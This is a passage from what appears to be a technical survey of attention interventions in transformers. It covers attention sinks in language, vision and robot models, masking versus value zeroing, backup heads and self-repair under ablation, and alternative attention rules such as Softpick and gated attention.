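The gap between 4.365 and 0.589 in the first layer may partly come from the short outputs that concerned Serrano and Smith. For a token that gives the source 92.9 percent of its attention, the output after masking is 14 times as long as the output after value zeroing. The second layer may work better with a wrong vector of normal length than with one close to zero. The experiment does not separate this effect of length from the effect of losing the source's content.

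### The same tests on vision transformers

A vision transformer treats square patches of an image as tokens and, unlike a language model, lets each token attend to those after it. Fesser and colleagues looked for both kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers such as DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled images. They classed a sink as no-op-like if its value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length. They classed it as broadcast-like if its value vector had a normal length and the head added vectors with nearly the same direction at every position. Both kinds occurred in the same model, with no-op-like sinks mainly in early and middle layers and broadcast-like sinks mainly in deeper ones.

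They then measured how much each intervention changed the patches' vectors in the final layer. For no-op-like sinks, zeroing the sink's value changed these vectors little, as did replacing it with the head's average sink value or with the sink's value from another image. Inserting an ordinary token's value or masking the sink changed them much more, as in the constructed task.

For broadcast-like sinks, zeroing the value and masking the token each changed the final vectors substantially. Masking was disruptive for both kinds of sink, so masking alone could not have distinguished them.

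The evidence for no-op sinks is a little weaker than the number of tests suggests. The researchers selected these sinks for their short value vectors, and the immediate effect of zeroing a value is the vector's length times its attention weight, so a small effect was almost guaranteed. Masking adds more evidence because its result depends on the values of the tokens that receive the freed attention.

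The researchers changed their account of broadcasting after finding that replacing a broadcast-like sink's value with the head's average, or with the value from another image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. In the heads they tested, the sink therefore seems to add largely the same vector whatever the image shows. Unlike the source in the constructed task, it may not pass on any information about the input. Zeroing could not have shown this, because it removes both the constant and the varying parts of a value.

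### A robot controller where the tests disagree

The sinks in the constructed tasks behave as the formulas for a single head would suggest. Zheng and colleagues found a case that is harder to explain when they studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that receives camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's next 50 actions. The model starts from random noise and refines all 50 actions together in ten steps. The robot carries out the first five actions, and the model then produces a new set.

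The first token in the model's input looks like a typical sink. Its average attention weight was 0.78 in the layer where it received the most attention relative to other tokens. Its value in that layer had a length of 0.73, against a median of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for words. The researchers intervened on this token and compared the final actions with those of the unaltered model, starting from the same observation and noise. They also ran 250 simulated kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer, under each condition.

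| Intervention on the opening token | Median change in the actions | Tasks completed, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Mask it | 0.036 | 116 |
| Zero its value | 0.238 | 140 |
| Use its value from another observation | 0.003 | 107 |

For comparison, two runs of the unaltered model on the same observation with different noise differ by about 0.33. Zeroing the opening token's value vector therefore changed the actions substantially, although that vector is short. Replacing it with the value vector from another observation barely changed them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the token supplies an approximately constant vector, and that the model depends on that vector being present but not on its small variations.

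Masking also removes that constant vector, yet it changed the actions less than value zeroing in all 15 starting states. One possible reason is that the tokens receiving the redistributed attention supply something similar, so the head's output stays about the same. Zheng and colleagues tested this by computing how much each intervention changed the attention layer's output, keeping the original queries, keys and values.

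They split the effect of masking into the loss of the opening token's contribution, $B$, and the gain of $C$, the contribution the other tokens make with the attention that masking frees. Value zeroing changes the layer's output by $-B$, and masking changes it by $C - B$. If the other tokens made up for the loss, $C$ would be close to $B$, and masking would hardly change the output.

Masking changed the attention layer's output almost twice as much as value zeroing did (the change had an average length of 5.67, compared with 2.96), but it had a smaller effect on the final actions. Later layers or later refinement steps must treat the two disturbances differently, though Zheng and colleagues did not find out how.

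The gap at the attention layer may be even larger than these averages, because they leave out the positions where masking multiplies the other weights by the largest factors. Dividing by $1 - a_k$ becomes numerically unstable when the opening token has nearly all the attention, so the researchers excluded every query position where its weight exceeded 0.9999 in any head. This removed only 2.8 percent of positions overall, but about half of the positions in the layer where the token dominates most.

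Zeroing the value made the robot more successful at its tasks, by 13.2 percentage points in one run (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4) and 6.0 points in a second. Halving the value raised success by 5.6 points. Masking raised it by 3.6 points, with an interval that included zero. The size of these gains is uncertain because the unaltered model completed 107 tasks in one run and 114 in another. Zheng and colleagues tested only one version of the model and do not know why removing the value helps.

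A large change in the actions is therefore not the same as damage, as another experiment by Zheng and colleagues also shows. They replaced the values of two of the 50 action tokens with values from another observation of the same task, keeping the original lengths. Replacing the values of the first and last tokens moved the executed actions by about 0.016 on average for two of the three sources of replacement values, and the robot's success rate fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. Replacing the values of two tokens near the start moved the executed actions by only 0.006, but the success rate fell by 28 points.

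Masking and value zeroing did agree on the first and last action tokens. The unaltered model completed 113 of 250 tasks in that run, compared with 121 after masking both tokens and 120 after zeroing their values. Neither increase was statistically significant. The two tokens together received only 5.4 percent of the attention that went to action tokens, so masking them redistributed little attention on average. But on individual tasks the interventions changed the success rate by between −8 and +10 points, so the tokens could still matter in some situations.

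### Where the freed attention goes

Masking a token redistributes its attention to the other tokens in proportion to their current weights, but a researcher can also choose where to send it. Some earlier work on models that answer questions about images did this, on the theory that sink tokens in the image draw attention away from the part the question is about. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested this theory on ten such models, using questions about a small object in a large image. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box around the object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention within the image were spread evenly.

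In seven of the ten models, these sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest. Their keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the model's text sink, a token, such as the first one, that attracts attention in every prompt. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91 to 97 percent of the attention within the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9 percent.

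To remove an image sink, Zhang and colleagues changed its key so that it matched the text sink's key no better than a typical image token's does. This lowers the sink's score without setting it to minus infinity, and softmax then redistributes the attention it loses. They tested four models that have image sinks and let every token attend to all earlier ones. The text sink's share of the attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention to the object the question was about stayed the same. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

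This would be expected if softmax gives most of the freed attention to the token that already has the most. The text sink usually has a small value too, which points in the same direction as the image sinks' values. In the layer where the image sinks were strongest, they held 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the attention output. Moving attention from the image sinks to the text sink therefore changes the output very little.

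In the no-op task of Fesser and colleagues, masking the sink did serious damage because the sequence had no other token with a small value. The text sink, however, can substitute for the image sinks. Whether removing a sink changes a model's answers also depends on which other tokens can receive its attention.

Zhang and colleagues also forced the freed attention onto the image instead of letting it return to the text sink. Attention to the relevant object rose by up to 2.6 times, and the model's output changed more than it did after the edit to the keys, but accuracy stayed the same. The object covered only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the image tokens, so its share of attention may still have been small. The result is evidence against the idea that these models fail because sinks take attention away from the right place, at least for increases of this size.

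The edit to the keys did change what someone would read off an attention map. Before the edit, the image token with the most attention was never inside the object's box in these four models. Afterwards, it was inside the box for 16 to 72 percent of images, depending on the model. The object itself gained no attention, but in those images the sinks no longer received more than it did.

The Gemma-4 models were an exception. Most of their layers let a token attend only to a limited stretch of preceding tokens, so tokens in the question are often too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks in these layers instead, and their value vectors have an ordinary length. Editing the keys changed the output more than in the other models with sinks, most clearly in the 12-billion-parameter version, and did not remove the sinks from the attention map. The Gemma-4 models therefore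 do use the values of their sinks, which shows that sinks are not always empty.

### Reading and reporting the two tests

When a study runs both tests, the combination narrows down the possible explanations further than either result alone.

| Effect of zeroing the value | Effect of masking | Explanation to consider first |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The token had little attention, or another token with a small value took over its share |
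| Small | Large | The token kept attention away from tokens with larger values |
| Large | Small | The tokens that took over the attention supplied much the same content |
| Large | Large | The token supplied something that the others did not |

These explanations apply to the head's output. The robot controller's opening token fits the third row if one looks only at the final actions, but the measurements at the attention layer ruled that explanation out. A study should therefore measure the effect on both the head's output and the final output, because a change in the final output alone cannot show what happened inside the head, and a change in the head's output may not affect the answer.

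A study should also report the token's original weight, because it determines how strongly masking amplifies the other tokens' weights. Averaging the weight over many query positions can hide this effect, as it did in the no-op task. A study that leaves out positions where the division becomes unstable should state how many it left out and in which layers.

A study should also list the tokens that received the freed attention and the size of their values. The claim that the model can do without a sink means something different if the attention moved to a second sink than if it spread over ordinary words. If the experimenter chose where the attention went, the result applies to that particular reallocation, not to the removal of the token.

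Replacing a value can answer questions that removing it cannot. Placing an ordinary value at the sink shows whether attention there can carry information, and substituting the sink's value from another input shows whether its content depends on the input. Both tests leave the attention weights in that head unchanged. The study should also state whether later layers recomputed their attention after the change or kept their original patterns, since otherwise readers cannot tell how much of the effect came from heads that the experimenter did not directly change.

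## What other heads do after one head is changed

Masking a token or zeroing its value in one head changes that head's output. This change passes through the residual stream and can shift attention in later heads that the experimenter did not modify.

Suppose that an earlier head adds a vector $h$ to the residual stream at query position $i$. Leaving out the rescaling that most models apply first, a later head's score for key position $j$ becomes

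$$s'_{ij} = W_Q(x_i + h)\cdot k_j = s_{ij} + (W_Q h)\cdot k_j$$

The vector $h$ adds a different amount to each key position's score, and softmax turns the new scores into new weights. Suppose the later head can attend only to "Mary" and "John" and gives both a score of 2, so each gets half of the attention. If $h$ lowers the score of "John" by 3 and doesn't change the score of "Mary", then "Mary" gets 0.95 of the attention. Ablating the earlier head removes $h$, so each name gets half again.

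### Heads that suppress a repeated name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a dependence of this kind in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences.

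Three heads near the end of the model, the name movers, raise the logit of "Mary" the most. At the last token they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy the name, as they would any other name. When the researchers passed names through these heads' value and output matrices, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. A name mover that attended to "John" would raise the logit of "John", so the model's answer depends on where these heads attend.

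Four heads in earlier layers largely determine where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, "John". At the last token, these heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and their output feeds into the name movers' queries.

To test this link, the researchers used a technique they call path patching. They replaced only the four heads' contribution to the name movers' queries with the contribution those heads make on a sentence with three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference fell. Further tests separated two signals in the heads' output. One identifies the repeated name, and the other, which has the larger effect, identifies the position where that name first appeared. Together they account for the whole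 average gap between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

Both signals concern "John", so "Mary" seems to get the attention because "John" loses it, as in the example with two scores. But the published comparison uses attention weights, so it does not show whether the score of "Mary" stayed the same.

If repeating a name reduces the attention it gets, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should make the model worse at choosing "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64. The result fits their account, though they note that the name-suppressing heads also attend to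 the second "Mary" in these sentences, a pattern they had not studied.

### Ablating the heads that copy the name

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Eight other heads, which they call backup name movers, had compensated for much of the loss.

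Before the ablation, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, which adds nothing to the difference between the names' logits. One favoured the first "John" and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues also found two negative heads, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained in *Copy Suppression* what the negative heads do in ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, a negative head attends to that token and lowers its logit. For example, earlier layers predict "love" after "All's fair in love and", and the negative head lowers that prediction, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimated that this behaviour accounts for at least 76.9 percent of one negative head's effect on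 the model's predictions.

In the indirect-object task, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and the negative heads then attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues measured this dependence by replacing the name-mover outputs that the negative heads receive with outputs from sentences containing other names. The negative heads then attended to "Mary" and the first "John" almost equally. The two attention weights differed by 0.08 in one head and 0.0006 in the other.

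Backup heads respond in the opposite direction. The name movers' output makes these heads attend less to the name it contains, so ablating the name movers makes them attend to that name more. McDougall and colleagues found this in the model's weights by combining the name movers' output matrices with the query and key matrices of later heads and checking how each later head ranked 141 names.

| Heads changed | Later heads affected | Shift in the later heads' attention | Effect on the logit difference |
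|---|---|---|---|
| Name-suppressing heads | Name movers | From "Mary" to the first "John" | Falls, because they copy "Mary" less |
| Name movers | Negative heads | Away from "Mary" | Rises, because they suppress "Mary" less |
| Name movers | Backup heads | Towards "Mary" | Rises, because they copy "Mary" more |

McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after, to measure how much of the compensation came from each head. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total change. They subtracted less once the signal they respond to was gone, rather than doing anything new.

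Attention has to be the main route here because information in a transformer moves only forwards through the text, and the name movers act at the last token. An ablation at that token leaves the keys and values at "Mary" and "John" unchanged. It can change only the later heads' queries at the last token, along with that token's own key and value. If a backup head then copies more from "Mary", it must be giving "Mary" more attention.

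It is less clear which part of the name movers' output causes the shift. McDougall and colleagues split that output into the part that directly raises the logit of "Mary" and the rest, then added increasing amounts of each to later heads' queries. The negative heads attended more to "Mary" as the first part increased. The backup heads attended less to "Mary" as the whole output increased, but increasing the first part alone did not have the same effect. So backup heads respond to something in the name movers' output besides its direct effect on the logit of "Mary", and nobody has yet identified what.

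### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so may encourage spare capacity. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout.

"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated a whole attention layer at the last token by substituting its output on 15 other prompts. It compared the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as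 large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it had in the intact model. Across the middle layers, later parts restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Some of this compensation came from MLPs. Late MLPs tended to lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. The MLPs' share grew with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs. MLPs have no attention weights, so this part of the compensation cannot be a shift of attention within them.

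The part that came from later attention layers was probably a shift of attention, as in the indirect-object task, because the ablation was at the last token and so left the keys and values at earlier positions unchanged. However, McGrath and colleagues studied only whole layers and did not identify which heads had shifted.

### Repair without any later head

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one head at a time on ordinary text rather than selected prompts. For their main example, Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

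Many heads in later layers were partly repaired in this sense, across several families of models. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Some tokens showed almost none, and on others the correct logit rose after the ablation.

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no later head or MLP could respond to the ablation. The cause is layer normalization. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and $\Delta \text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the correct logit changes by

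$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The smaller divisor offsets almost two fifths of the drop, even though no part of the model does anything different.

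Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They consider the figure rough because the ratio can take extreme values, so they limited it to between 0 and 100 percent. Small sets of MLP neurons also made up for some of the effect. In Llama-7B, for one head near the end of the model, the most active repairing neuron in the last layer made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases they examined.

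### Dividing the repair among its causes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the indirect-object task and separated these causes exactly. They ablated the heads that copy the correct name, starting with those that contributed most, and used the identity

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and $H$ is the drop in the logit difference that remains at the output. $R$ is the reduction in what negative heads subtract, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final rescaling.

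In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Negative heads supplied 0.32 of this, other heads and MLPs 0.51, and rescaling the remaining 0.14 or so. If the negative heads work as they do in GPT-2 small, about a third of the repair comes from their attention moving away from the correct name. It is harder to say how much of the 0.51 comes from attention, because that figure combines heads with MLPs and changes in opposite directions cancel.

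How much of the lost contribution a model recovers depends on its size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, trained on the same text in the same order, at a point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits and ended up slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12.

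Compensation was greater in the smallest model partly because its negative heads had more suppression to release. In the intact models, these heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest and 0.2 in the largest. Other heads also responded less in the largest model. In a related test, they offset about 9 percent of the loss remaining after the negative heads had responded, compared with about 80 percent in the smallest. The researchers report a similar trend in the OPT models. GPT-2 small is where backup heads have been studied most closely, but these results make it a doubtful guide to how much compensation to expect in larger models, at least on this task.

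### Whether backup heads wait for a failure

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. Ablating the three name movers raised the backup heads' contribution to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

The researchers then ablated the name movers while holding the backup heads' outputs at their original values. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backup heads' response helps preserve the answer. This drop is about half of the 1.11 by which the backup heads' contribution had grown, so other parts of the model probably adjusted too. Because the researchers held whole outputs fixed and not only attention weights, the test does not isolate the effect of the shift in attention.

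Gong and colleagues also show why testing heads one at a time can miss backup heads. They prove that a backup head that is completely inactive in the intact model can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement made on that model, including the effect of ablating it alone. The two differ only once the main heads are removed.

Researchers ablated each candidate head with and without the name movers in place, then ranked the candidates by how much more their ablation mattered when the name movers were missing. This ranked a known backup head above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed three other heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the figure fell to 40 percent, which is below chance. The response therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly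 the model is disturbed.

The method was much less exact in a broader test that compared its rankings of heads with the repair each head actually contributed. The two agreed to some degree in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

Rushing and Nanda had already questioned the idea of dedicated backups. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even when nothing is ablated. The heads also began copying names in the indirect-object task when they were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the job, and that the earliest one usually does it and leaves a signal that suppresses the later ones. They saw little sign of repair for previous-token heads or induction heads, so the idea does not fit every head.

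A stronger version of this view appears in Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that a later part's response to an ablation follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

In this equation, $\lambda$ is the dose of the intervention and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed coefficient that applies with or without ablation. A part with the right sign of $\gamma_r$ always pushes against the signal, and removing the signal only makes this visible. On a task about judging facts, 68 of the 81 directions identified in four models followed this rule.

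The negative heads fit this description well, because they subtract in response to what the name movers write. Backup heads may fit it less well over a wide range of doses, because their response passes through a softmax. An attention weight levels off as it approaches 0 or 1, so the response cannot stay linear. In both accounts, the ablation leaves the later head's matrices unchanged, and the head's attention shifts because its query has changed.

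### Freezing the other heads' attention

Ablation studies usually measure how much a later head contributes, which depends on both where the head attends and what it copies. Keeping the other heads' attention patterns fixed tests the role of attention more directly. Kamath and colleagues did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same work that split attention scores into feature pairs.

Kamath and colleagues gave a model the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally". Some heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because the key at "Sally" contains a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed that feature from the keys of selected heads only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

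Getting this result required altering roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When the other heads' attention patterns were frozen, fewer than half as many heads were enough. One possible explanation is the Hydra effect, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier head stops. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and leaves it for later work.

The comparison shows that the difference must come from changes in where the unaltered heads attend. Simple duplication cannot explain it, because heads that had been copying "Sally" all along would do so whether or not the researchers froze their attention patterns.

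But those changes could be in negative heads rather than in new heads attending to "Sally". If negative heads attended less to "Sally" once the model predicted it less strongly, that would also protect the answer, and freezing their patterns would remove that protection. Kamath and colleagues did not report which heads shifted or by how much. Their result also comes from a commercial model, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured weak compensation in open models of up to 12 billion parameters on a different task, so the two findings do not settle how compensation changes with scale.

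### Errors in ablation practice

These results all depend on ablating the intended head, which is easy to get wrong. GPT-2 joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Setting one head's section to zero before the multiplication removes that head. After the multiplication, every section mixes the outputs of all 12 heads, so setting one section to zero removes a little of each head.

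Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. Each prompt was four random words followed by the first three again, and the model had to produce the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in both ways. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and none of the five heads that seemed most important under one method were in the top five under the other. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

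Huang does not estimate how common the mistake is or show that the studies of backup heads made it. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers, so they did not have to separate one head from another. For studies of single heads, the finding means that a ranking of important heads is reliable only if the code that produced it is correct.

Even with correct code, the effect of ablating a head can be hard to interpret. Ablating the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word on the copying task by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But it also substantially affected an unrelated arithmetic task. The extra effect on copying, relative to arithmetic, was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads were in the first two layers.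 Almost every later head reads what those layers write, so ablating a head there may disturb attention throughout the model instead of removing one function.

The choice of measure can also make it look as if other heads compensated when they didn't. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones. An ablation could make the model much less confident on the copying task without changing its answers, and no ablation could lower its arithmetic accuracy below zero. If a model still answers correctly after losing a head, later heads may have compensated, or the model's original margin may have been large enough to keep the answer correct without them.

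The choice of replacement for a head's output also matters. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because they gave noisy results. Replacing the output with an average removes the particular name but keeps whatever is the same in every sentence, such as a general signal that the head is writing a name. If that signal is part of what suppresses the backup heads, an average would preserve it and a zero would remove it, so the two ablations could change the backup heads' attention by different amounts.

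Replacing a head's output with zeros also disturbs the final rescaling more than replacing it with the head's output on other text. Rushing and Nanda compared the two on the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Zeros amplified the remaining logits on all of these tokens, and output from other text did so on 91 percent.

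## Models trained with other attention rules

Ablating a head or masking a token disturbs a model that has already adapted to softmax. Researchers can also replace softmax before training and test whether attention sinks and the dependence between tokens still appear.

According to Su and colleagues, a widely discussed explanation of sinks is that softmax weights must sum to one. But this fixed total is only one of three softmax properties that people often conflate. The weights also share a denominator, which makes each weight depend on every other token's score. And a head can output almost nothing only by attending to tokens whose values are small or cancel out. Other attention rules keep only some of these properties, so they help show which property causes sinks and which causes redistribution.

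### What each rule keeps

As before, $z_i$ is a token's score, $a_i$ its weight and $S$ the softmax sum, and $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Four alternatives change the formula for the weights:

$$\text{softmax plus one: } a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1 + S} \qquad\qquad \text{Softpick: } a_i = \frac{\max(e^{z_i} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_j |e^{z_j} - 1|}$$

$$\text{sigmoid: } a_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_i + b)}} \qquad\qquad \text{ReLU: } a_i = \frac{\max(z_i,\, 0)}{n}$$

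Softpick comes from Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*. The sigmoid rule has a bias $b$, which can be learned or fixed.

Gated attention, which Zihan Qiu and others proposed in 2025, leaves the softmax weights alone and multiplies the head's output by a gate:

$$o = g \odot \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad g = \sigma(W_g x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the query position, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which returns numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, wherever it attends.

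The last column of the table shows the weight of "capital" before and after masking "France", for the earlier head that gave "France", "capital" and "of" scores of 5, 1 and 0. The sigmoid row uses $b = -\log n$.

| Rule | Weights sum to one | Shared denominator | Head can output nothing | Weight of "capital" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | Yes | Only through small or cancelling values | 0.018 → 0.73 |
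| Gated softmax | Yes | Yes | Nearly, by closing the gate | 0.018 → 0.73 |
| Softmax plus one | No | Yes | Nearly, if all scores are far below zero | 0.018 → 0.58 |
| Softpick | Not always | Yes | Yes | 0.012 → 0.63 |
| Sigmoid | No | No | Nearly | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| ReLU | No | No | Yes | 0.33 → 0.33 |

Attention can be redistributed even when the weights don't sum to a fixed total. Under softmax plus one, the total varies, but masking "France" still multiplies the weight of "capital" by 32. The constant added to the denominator acts exactly like the empty token that Gong analysed, which has a score of 0 and a value of zero. It gives every head a sink that is not part of the text.

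With sigmoid or ReLU attention, each token's weight depends only on its own score and sometimes on the number of tokens, $n$. Masking token $k$ and zeroing its value therefore both change the head's output by $-a_k v_k$, whereas in a softmax head the two interventions can give opposite results. Deleting the word from the text can still have a different effect, because lowering $n$ slightly raises the remaining weights even if no score changes.

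In softpick, a token with a score of 0 gets no attention and adds nothing to the denominator, so it doesn't dilute the others. A token with a negative score also gets no attention, but it adds a term to the denominator that approaches 1 as the score falls. Raising a negative score towards zero therefore increases the other tokens' weights, whereas in softmax raising one token's score always lowers the others' weights. Setting a score to minus infinity leaves a term of 1 in the denominator, and removing that term too would raise the weight on "capital" from 0.63 to 1.

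### Sinks in language models without softmax

Zuhri and colleagues trained two language models from scratch, one with softmax and one with Softpick, at each of two sizes, 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They set the threshold for a sink head at an average weight of 0.3 on the first token. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, SciQ contains science questions, and lower perplexity on WikiText is better.

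| | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink heads | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| WikiText perplexity | 23.85 | 24.32 | 15.10 | 17.87 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| SciQ accuracy | 74.9% | 77.3% | 86.4% | 80.4% |

Softpick removed the sinks at both sizes, but it matched softmax only in the smaller model. Zuhri and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why it did worse than softmax in the larger one.

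One problem with Softpick is that negative scores accumulate in the denominator. Suppose a token has a score of 5 and each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens has a score of −5. Softmax gives the relevant token 0.96 of the attention, while Softpick gives it 0.13, because each irrelevant token adds almost 1 to the denominator. Scaling up the scores on longer texts did not help the small model retrieve a key hidden in a long text, and it made training worse.

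The other hypothesis concerns heads that are rarely active. Zuhri and colleagues called a head dead if its output was below one millionth on at least 95 percent of tokens. At the end of training, 9 percent of heads in the smaller Softpick model and 21 percent in the larger one were dead. Switching these heads off barely affected the larger model, whose WikiText perplexity rose from 20.9 to 21.5, but in the smaller model it rose from 26.5 to 65.4. The smaller model's dead heads therefore mattered on the few tokens where they were active, much like Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, but they didn't need a sink for the other tokens.

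To compare more rules, Zuhri and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter models for 10,000 steps, a tenth of the full run. One was a rectified softmax, which excludes every token with a negative score and applies ordinary softmax to the rest. Another was the rule from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which adds a learned term to the softmax denominator.

| Rule | Sink heads after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
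| Softmax | 34.9% |
| Rectified softmax | 25.6% |
| Softmax plus one | 16.4% |
| Learned term in the denominator | 8.8% |
| Gated softmax | 2.0% |
| Softpick | 0.0% |

The most informative row is the gated model, which keeps the fixed total and the shared denominator but loses almost all of its sinks. So those two properties are not enough to produce sinks once a head has another way to output nothing. The rectified softmax can give individual tokens a weight of exactly zero, but the remaining weights still sum to one, and most of the sinks remain. Softmax plus one lets a head output almost nothing, but only if every score is well below zero, which may be harder to learn than raising the score of one token that is always there. These runs were too short for benchmarks, so they don't show how each rule affects performance.

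Sun and colleagues found the same effect of gating in 7-billion-parameter models and also varied what the gate could depend on. Separate gates for each head or channel, computed from the current hidden vector, eliminated sinks with little effect on perplexity. A single gate per token, shared by all heads, left more sinks and slightly raised perplexity. Gates that depended only on the token's position or initial embedding, or on nothing, left strong sinks. A head seems to stop using a sink only if the gate can switch off that head separately and depends on the text. We would expect this if sinks serve to switch heads off in some contexts but not others.

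Some released models already use these alternatives. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report weaker sinks in Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, than in the other models they examined. In GPT-OSS, the learned term receives the attention that would otherwise go to a sink, so sinks on real tokens effectively disappear.

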